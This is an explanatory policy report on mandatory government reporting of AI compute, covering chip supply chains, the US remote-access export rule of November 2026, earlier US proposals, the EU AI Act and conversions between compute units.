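# Mandatory reporting of AI compute: thresholds, intermediaries and data quality

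## What compute reporting is and who takes part

Compute reporting is a legal duty on companies to tell a government how much computing power (compute) for artificial intelligence (AI) they own, rent out or use. Compute is used to train AI systems, which means building them from data, and to run the finished systems for users. A few governments have written such duties into law, and others plan to. Private companies own most of the machines, so officials who want to know how much AI compute a country has, and who uses it, must rely on what firms file.

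In Malaysia, data centres made up 35.2% of the investment that the authorities approved between January and September 2026. Yet on 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing AI chips from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips run much of the world's AI, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. In November he had announced plans for a law requiring data centres to declare their operators, their locations and the number of chips they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry also lacked details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, was not surprised, because nobody had ever required operators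 to disclose their customers and most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

### Chips and data centres

Most AI work runs on chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia originally developed for computer graphics. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead, so analysts often convert them to a common unit. The research group Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100, which can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one newer GB200 chip as about 2.5 "H100-equivalents".

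A data centre is the building that houses the chips and the electricity supply, cooling and network they need. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its compute at 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. That is enough power for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### From the chip designer to the application

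Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the final products. Nvidia owns the chips until it sells them, and nobody has used them by then. It often sells to a firm other than the one that will run them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) separates direct customers, including server makers and distributors, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Nvidia can give only estimates for the indirect customers. It is the one company that knows how many of its chips exist, but it does not know exactly where they all end up.

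The chips next go to a server seller, which owns the machines briefly and normally uses none of them. In one publicly documented case, the seller was Aivres, a US company that builds AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. The delay between Nvidia's sale and a chip's first use affects counts of chips in use, and Epoch AI assumes it lasts between half a quarter and two quarters.

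Indosat became the owner of the 2,304 chips, and by October 2025 they were at its site in Jakarta. It is also the data centre operator, because it runs the site, and the cloud provider, because it rents the machines to a customer over a network. The customer, INF Tech, is a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health. It owns none of the hardware but directs the work that runs on it. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal.

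Indosat combines three roles that often belong to separate companies. Outside investors may own part of a data centre. The operator may provide only space and power to customers who install their own machines, an arrangement called colocation. Such an operator neither owns nor uses the chips, and Tan thinks it may know little about who does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most AI development uses rented chips, and that a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

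A reseller, which rents chips and then rents them out to others, may also sit between the owner and the user. Nscale, a neocloud (a smaller, newer cloud company that concentrates on AI), owns a data centre at Narvik in northern Norway. In April 2026 it announced that it would add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips there, for Microsoft to rent from 2027. OpenAI had earlier planned to take capacity at Narvik directly, but it told ITPro that it would now get compute in Norway through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026). If so, Nscale owns and operates the data centre, Microsoft holds the contract, and OpenAI uses the chips.

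AI developers such as OpenAI train models and sell access to them. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Application companies, at the end of the chain, build products on a developer's model by sending requests to it, and they neither own nor operate the chips that run it. It is unsettled who counts as the user of this compute, because cloud companies also run developers' models on their own account. Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to serve its models and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's products built on its models and did not pay for the compute, so Epoch AI excludes that compute from OpenAI's figure. The choice of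 which company to assign the compute to changes the estimates by around 10–25%, even if every company reports accurately.

### The basic terms

*Holdings* are the chips a party owns or has reserved on a given date, so Indosat's holdings at the end of October 2025 included the 2,304 chips in Jakarta. *Use* is the computing done over a period. Those chips would supply about 1.66 million chip-hours if they ran continuously for thirty days. Because holdings include both owned and reserved chips, Indosat and INF Tech could each truthfully report the same batch unless the form separates the two categories.

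The *respondent* is the firm or person legally required to file, which under Malaysia's plan would be the data centre operator. The *reporting threshold* is the size below which a firm need not file. With a threshold of 3,000 chips, for instance, Indosat could have left out the Jakarta batch. An *intermediary* is a respondent that reports assets or services that someone else holds or uses. A bank is an intermediary when it files on shares it keeps for clients, and Microsoft would be one if it filed on OpenAI's work in Norway.

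The *ultimate user* is the party that directs the computing work, however many resellers stand between it and the chips. In the Jakarta case, that is INF Tech. An application company that only sends requests to a finished model probably does not qualify. Financial regulation has a related concept, the beneficial owner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposes identity checks on cloud customers modelled on those of banks, cites the US definition: an individual who exercises substantial control over a company or controls at least 25% of it. The two terms should be kept separate because a beneficial owner is the person behind a company, not the party behind a computing job.

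A *benchmark survey* is an occasional, fuller survey that statisticians use to check and correct routine reports. The US Treasury, for example, collects monthly and quarterly forms on cross-border investment and also runs annual and benchmark surveys.

### Three purposes

A government may want statistics on all the AI compute in its country. These require a complete total, or at least an estimate of how much is missing, but the data can be late and anonymous. Small holders matter because together they own a large share. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A scheme that covered only those five would miss about 29% of the world total, and a larger share in any country where smaller clouds dominate.

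Unlike a national total, an alert about a large user must name that user quickly, and it is needed only for the few biggest. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, aimed to produce such alerts. Cloud providers were to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The order also set a reporting threshold for large computing clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) judged that this threshold would miss some clusters able to train such models but would still identify the companies that matter. That seems acceptable for alerts, but a national total built on the same reports would omit an unknown amount of compute. Compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers it a good rough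 guide to risk for general-purpose frontier systems but not necessarily for narrow capabilities, so alerts could miss a small but dangerous project even if every respondent filed perfectly.

Enforcement of export rules depends instead on the nationality of the customer's parent company. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents its rule of November 2026 as a way to stop firms from evading limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (*News and Updates*, 2026). The rule's threshold is in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know it will give more than 12 million TPP,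 summed over its chips, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places. The rule also extends to the customer's customer, according to the law firm. An H100 comes to about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 such chips. By the same arithmetic, the Jakarta batch comes to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. Even an accurate count of chips by site would be of little help in enforcing this rule.

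A reporting scheme that suits one purpose can serve another badly. Johari has said that under the Malaysian plan, data centres will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls: "It will not cover other GPUs." That suits Washington's enforcement, and perhaps Malaysia's own wish to stop illegal re-exports, but it would leave every uncontrolled chip out of a measure of Malaysia's AI compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. An anonymous annual count might produce good statistics but would catch almost none of these shipments.

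### Three kinds of error

A coverage gap is compute that exists but appears in no report. It includes chips held by firms below the reporting threshold, chips of types the rules don't cover, and smuggled chips, whose holders have a strong incentive not to report them.

Attribution error is compute that appears in a report under the wrong holder, user or country. For example, a statistic based only on Malaysia's import declarations would still count GPUs as Malaysian after they were re-exported. Nvidia's accounts suggest how large the error can be. The company assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, which puts $42.3 billion in Taiwan for the fiscal year to January 2026. But Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76% of the data centre revenue from those Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The Taiwan figure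 would therefore be mostly wrong as a measure of where AI chips go, even though the invoices behind it are correct.

Double counting occurs when two respondents report the same compute, and resale makes it more likely. Suppose Microsoft passes 30,000 of the new Narvik chips on to OpenAI. The filing rule then determines how many times those chips are counted.

| Filing rule | Nscale files | Microsoft files | Total on record | User on record |
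|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners report the chips they own | 30,000 | nothing | 30,000 | none |
| Every provider reports what it rents out | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Owners report chips by direct customer | 30,000 | nothing | 30,000 | Microsoft |
| Owners report chips by ultimate user | 30,000 | nothing | 30,000 | OpenAI, if Nscale knows |

Counting compute by owner avoids double counting but hides who uses it. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns rented compute to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. Epoch AI's separate estimates of use rank OpenAI first among the five developers it tracks, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic third, with 1.19 million. Large firms can also rent compute from others while renting out their own. Microsoft agreed to rent about 100,000 chips from the neocloud Nebius for its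 own teams so that it could rent its own data centres to customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave*.

Coverage gaps lower the total and double counting raises it, so a total can look right even when both errors are large. Attribution errors don't change the worldwide total, but they make its breakdown wrong. Fixing one kind of error can worsen another. For example, requiring resellers as well as owners to file closes coverage gaps but creates duplicates.

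The steps in designing a reporting scheme depend on one another, so they have a natural order. The first is to review existing reporting duties, since a new form that ignores them will duplicate them. The next is to decide what to count, because a threshold can't be set without a unit. The threshold in turn determines much of the coverage gap. Designers then choose who files. US securities statistics offer long experience of relying on intermediaries, and much depends on what cloud providers know about their customers. The next steps are to collect and check the reports, then run benchmark surveys to correct them. Only then can anyone estimate how far reported compute is from actual compute.

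## The rules that require reports on AI compute

As of December 2026, no US or EU rule in force would give officials a total for AI compute. Several rules require firms to disclose some information about it, but officials wrote them to detect particular cases, such as a very large training run or a Chinese company renting chips in Southeast Asia. Two US proposals from 2024 came closer to routine reporting, but neither took effect. In the table, 10^26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

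| Rule | What it covers | Threshold | Who files | How often | Reaches the ultimate user? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on training runs and clusters, September 2024 | Training runs and clusters, current or planned | 10^26 operations per run; 10^20 operations a second per cluster | Developer; holder of the cluster | Quarterly | Developers yes, a cluster's customers no | Never took effect |
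| US proposal on cloud customers, January 2024 | Large training runs by foreign customers | Left to the Commerce Department | US cloud provider | Within 15 days | Yes, through resellers | Never took effect |
| US remote-access rule: licences | Chips for data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | 12,000,000 TPP of access | Chip exporter, or data centre if use changes | Per shipment or change of use | Yes, up to the parent company | In force |
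| US remote-access rule: recommender exception | Compute provided to each such company | As above | Firm using the exception | When it uses the exception | Yes | In force |
| US remote-access rule: section 743.10 | Chips sent to US-headquartered firms in five countries | Advanced chips only | Exporter | Monthly | No, only recipient and parent | In force |
| US licence applications for H200-class chips to China | Remote users of the chips | Every application | Applicant | Once per application | Yes | In force |
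| US chip-factory reports, section 743.9 | Chips made for some designers | Advanced chips only | Chip factory | Quarterly | No | In force in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute of general-purpose models | 10^25 operations | Developer | Once per model | The developer is the user | In force |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | Safety plans and incidents, no compute figure | 10^26 operations | Developer | Varies | No | California in force, New York from January 2027 |

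### The 2024 proposal for quarterly notices

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to gather information on the most capable AI models and the largest computing clusters (groups of machines linked closely enough to work on one job). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a mandatory one-time survey of developers in January 2024. That September, it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

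A firm would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, or if it planned to do either within six months. Machines formed one cluster if a network faster than 300 gigabits a second connected them. BIS dropped the requirement in the executive order's provisional definition that the machines be in a single data centre.

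Few firms could have reached these thresholds. A cluster needs about 50,500 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and about 101,000 at 16-bit precision, where the chip is half as fast. The proposal did not specify a precision, so two firms with identical clusters of 60,000 H100s could have disagreed about whether they had to file. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations if it could run at its theoretical maximum speed throughout.

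Firms would have had to email notices to BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, giving firms 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A firm with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters, so that BIS could tell inactivity from a failure to report.

The duty applied to American citizens and residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. It fell on whoever trained the model or possessed the cluster. If OpenAI had trained a model on a Microsoft cluster, OpenAI would have reported the training run and Microsoft the hardware, but the draft did not require Microsoft to name OpenAI. The draft also did not say whether renting an entire cluster counted as possessing it. If it did,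 the renter and the owner would both have reported the same machines.

The executive order called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but the draft regulation did not guarantee that BIS would ask for the size of any cluster. The four topics it listed for BIS's questions all concerned models: training activities, ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), test results, and safety. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have asked about other things.

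BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported. A national total based on these reports would have left out almost every holder of AI chips in the country. The law under which BIS proposed to collect the information also restricts publication of what firms submit.

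BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but not the legal power to do so, because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. A later administration could revive the scheme without a new law.

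### The proposal on cloud customers

The Commerce Department's other proposal, from January 2024, would have required intermediaries to report. It was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously, and the second, Executive Order 14110, expanded the first to cover AI training.

US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer used the service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days. The department was to define the technical conditions for such a model. Until then, the executive order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations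 on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second.

This is the only American scheme built around cloud providers regularly reporting what their customers do, including those who buy through resellers. Even so, it would have produced only alerts about large training runs by foreign customers, and no reports on American customers. Running a finished model for millions of users would not have led to a report, however much compute it took.

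The department did not finalize the proposal. Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the AI mandate, but the 2021 order on customer identity remained in place. A 2023 research proposal for a Know-Your-Customer scheme for compute providers would have gone further, but it had no legal force.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a third country if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. It was much less clear whether a Chinese company needed a licence to rent the same chips. In 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI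 chips, and the National Law Review (2026) links their rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Federal Register document 2026-23529. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027. It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "AI", because a recent executive order changed the official term.

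**The licence trigger.** An exporter of advanced chips, or of servers containing them, needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a foreign data centre exceeds or will exceed the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for covered companies. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. The rule covers companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

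The National Law Review calculates that about 760 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five racks of the kind that Indosat bought for Jakarta would exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That limit applied to shipments, whereas the new one applies to the compute that a data centre makes available to the companies concerned. A centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese firms is therefore below the new limit, while one with 2,000 that rents them 800 is above it.

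Capacity spread over several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the rule by putting 400 chips for a Chinese customer in each of two cities and running them as one pool.

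It is less clear whether a provider must add its customers' compute together. Morrison Foerster and several other firms describe the limit as applying to compute for covered companies, in the plural, which suggests that eight Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for "a" company, which suggests that the limit applies to each customer separately. The difference matters a lot to a small cloud provider with many modest Chinese customers.

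Because the rules look at the ultimate parent, a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese. BIS expects data centres to check direct and indirect control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) treats this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent". BIS included it to deal with restructurings and spin-offs.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, the Singapore company is not covered, but the compute is still "for" the Beijing company. According to Holland & Knight, the same applies if the data centre's customer is "providing SI models to" a covered company. This is broader than the ultimate user as defined earlier, so a statistic based on this rule's users would assign some compute to Beijing that one based on ultimate users would assign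 to Singapore.

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter must check the data centre and also obtain information on how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

Malaysian operators bound by confidentiality agreements may now lose their supply of chips if they withhold information about their customers. Exporters must "obtain and be able to provide" this information but don't have to send it to the government automatically, so the most detailed records of who uses rented chips will stay in company files until BIS asks for them.

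**Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Exporters who ship without a licence must send the recipient a notice warning of this and keep a record of the notice, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains.

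Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define the phrase for this purpose. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that the phrase covers anything above 12 million TPP. If so, Indosat would need a licence to keep serving INF Tech on the full Jakarta batch.

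BIS also says that many such arrangements were never lawful. The October 2023 control applied to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this to include exports to a data centre where a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user. BIS says firms that read the control more narrowly should disclose their violations. The 2023 control has no minimum size. If a data centre rents all of its 600 H100s to one Beijing firm, it provides only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but on BIS's reading its exporter needed a licence all along. If a data centre with 20,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same firm, the rental exceeds the new limit even though it is well under 50 percent of total compute.

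Apart from licence applications, the rule creates two kinds of report. One comes with an exception that lets data centres provide covered companies with any amount of compute, without a licence, for "commercial recommender systems", tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. A firm relying on the exception must report the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks it performed. BIS will therefore receive a compute figure for a Chinese online shop that rents 5,000 H100s to rank its products, but no report on a Chinese start-up that rents 700 to train a language model, assuming the start-up is not the data centre's main user.

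The other kind of report, under the new section 743.10, is monthly. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence whatever the chips' intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Shipments to recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or have an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports them each month. The reports identify the parties, their ultimate parents and the destinations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that they contain detailed product information. According to Katten's summary, the American recipients must report, but Legal 500, WilmerHale and A&O Shearman say the supplier must, which seems the better reading.

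The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to the National Law Review, a chip installed there has not been exported, and an in-country transfer, in export law, happens only within a foreign country. A Shanghai company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone having to apply for a licence or file a report under this rule. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered that rental if the company was training a large enough model.

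The rule may also not survive in full. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule without that law. If a court rejected the control on remote access, exporters would also lose their main reason to collect data centres' customer checks. The monthly reports look more secure because they concern physical shipments, which BIS has long regulated.

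### Reports tied to chip licences and chip factories

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applicants must show, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they must also describe how the purchaser prevents unauthorised remote access, and some must list remote users. These lists name the ultimate users, which few compute rules require. But each list covers one proposed sale at one moment, and a cloud service's customers can change within weeks.

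A condition on volume may be more useful to a statistician. Pillsbury reports that shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. Applying this condition requires knowing how many H200s went to American users. Nvidia has only estimates for its indirect customers, so even this figure would be partly an estimate.

Chip factories must also report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). As of March 2026, Section 743.9 of its *Part 743* requires each factory to report, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many advanced chips it sold to each "authorized" designer, with the designer's name and the product names. Counting chips at the factory is attractive because there are few factories and nobody has resold the chips yet. However, factories may omit sales to authorised designers that are also on BIS's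 "approved" list, which includes Nvidia and AMD, the largest sellers of AI chips. The exemption makes sense because the rule is meant to spot unfamiliar designers that may be fronts for Chinese companies.

### The EU AI Act and the state laws

The EU's AI Act places the reporting duty on model developers. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has extra safety obligations if it used more than 10^25 operations to train the model, a tenth of the American proposal's figure. The Act presumes that such a model has capabilities that could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the condition, but the developer may argue that the model poses no such risk.

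These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaching them dates from August 2026. The compute that counts may be anywhere in the world, as long as the developer offers the model in the EU. The Commission could use the notices to compile the list of large models on the European market that the Act requires it to publish. But the notices would provide very little information about how much compute Europe has, because they include training done elsewhere and leave out European data centres that only run finished models.

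The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, even for models below 10^25 operations, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of most freely released open models are exempt. Compute figures therefore exist for many more models than the notices cover, but the developers hold them and no routine filing collects them.

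California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, but neither requires developers to report how much compute they used. California requires frontier developers to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety frameworks. New York's law has similar aims. An official could tell from a filing that a model passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. Neither law requires cloud providers to report on their customers.

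### How close these records come to a total

Combining the filings would help most in the five countries with the new licence requirement. Since 19 November, BIS has received licence applications for most recipients in Malaysia and monthly reports on the exempt American ones. Together, these should cover nearly all lawful new shipments of the advanced chips concerned, so BIS is now better placed to compile the list of chip importers that Malaysia's trade minister wants.

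Licence records would not show BIS how many chips are in Malaysia. They would omit chips that arrived before the rule, smuggled chips, and models too slow to need a licence. An exporter might also ship fewer chips than its licence allows, or ship them later. To calculate holdings from shipments, BIS would need a starting inventory and some record of chips that leave or wear out.

The same exercise fails in a country such as Norway. Norway is not one of the five countries, so the 30,000 chips that Nscale plans to install at Narvik need no monthly report. The remote-access rule would require a licence only if companies from China or another embargoed country used enough of them. That rule does not apply in the United States, where officials have no equivalent source. Malaysia's planned disclosure law, the EU's data centre reports and the US survey of data centre energy use would collect figures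 by site, which is another way to reach a total.

A programme within the AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other US rule to requiring a regular count of compute holdings. It allowed approved cloud companies to build data centres abroad with fewer licences if they kept most of their compute in the United States and allied countries. To show this, they had to measure their total AI computing power in aggregate TPP on set reporting dates, including chips owned by parents and subsidiaries. The conditions, reproduced on the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile, limited a company to 7% of its total in any single country outside the allied group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

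If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all joined, those figures would have covered much of the world's AI compute, broken down at least roughly by country. Even at its best, the programme would have counted only the compute that the companies owned, so compute that OpenAI rented from Microsoft would have appeared as Microsoft's. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the programme.

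## Choosing what is to be reported

Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, cloud companies would have measured compute by counting the chips they owned on a certain date, while under the EU AI Act, developers count the operations that went into one model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's performance, in operations per second, is the car's speed. A government that wants to know how much AI compute a country has needs the total performance of the country's chips, while one that wants to know how much compute a customer used needs the number of operations.

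Officials could ask for any of four quantities:

| Quantity | Who can measure it | From which records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | The developer | Training logs, the model's design | Experiments, serving users, and firms that train no large models |
| Installed capacity | The owner of the chips | Purchase invoices, inventories | Whether the chips are running, and for whom |
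| Chip-hours used or reserved in a period | The cloud provider, or the owner for its own use | Billing and scheduling records | How hard the chips worked |
| Electricity | The data centre operator | Meters and utility bills | Which chips used it, for whom, and how much went to AI |

### Converting between the units

Two formulas link most of these figures. The first gives the number of operations that a group of chips performs:

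operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications, and utilisation is the share of it that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts utilisation at 20–60% for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

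A cluster at the 2024 US proposal's threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at peak speed, about 29 days at 40% utilisation and about 58 days at 20%.

The other formula gives a chip's total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit precision (about 989.5 trillion operations a second) as at 8-bit, so its TPP is about 15,832 at both precisions. That makes TPP a convenient unit for hardware, because the owner doesn't need to know what precision its customers use. The November 2026 US limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit, or 758 H100s in both cases. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra safety duties.

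Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips have an installed capacity of about 158 million TPP, and the rental comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation throughout, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI allows about 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so the rental could use up to 31 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Calculating the number of operations from the electricity bill would require assuming a chip model, a precision and a utilisation rate.

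### Estimating a training run

Lawmakers have favoured counting the operations used in training, partly because developers can estimate the number before training starts. A threshold based on this count also spares small firms, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. Since compute is only a rough guide to danger, Pistillo and colleagues recommend using the count as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

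Developers can estimate the figure from their hardware records or from the model's design. The hardware method uses the operations formula above. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations assuming 50% utilisation at 16-bit precision.

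The design method counts the calculations that the model requires. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. "Parameter" is another name for a weight. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so for many language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the developer should count only those. The formula leaves out some calculations that are usually too small to matter. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

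Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and design methods for 23 models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and lets developers choose their method.

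Few outsiders could repeat the design calculation. For several of their largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know how much of that time went to training. In that case, it can give only an upper limit on the size of the run.

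### Capacity, chip-hours and electricity

Installed capacity is probably the easiest of the four quantities to define. The owner lists its chips on a given date and looks up the TPP of each model. The conversion makes a large difference. For example, Epoch AI treats roughly 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana as equivalent to 470,000 H100s. The form has to specify whether to include chips that have arrived but are not yet running, because owners could disagree about this.

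Peak speed is also becoming a less reliable guide to what chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. TPP also depends on peak speed, so a national series in TPP would probably have understated growth in useful capacity for this work.

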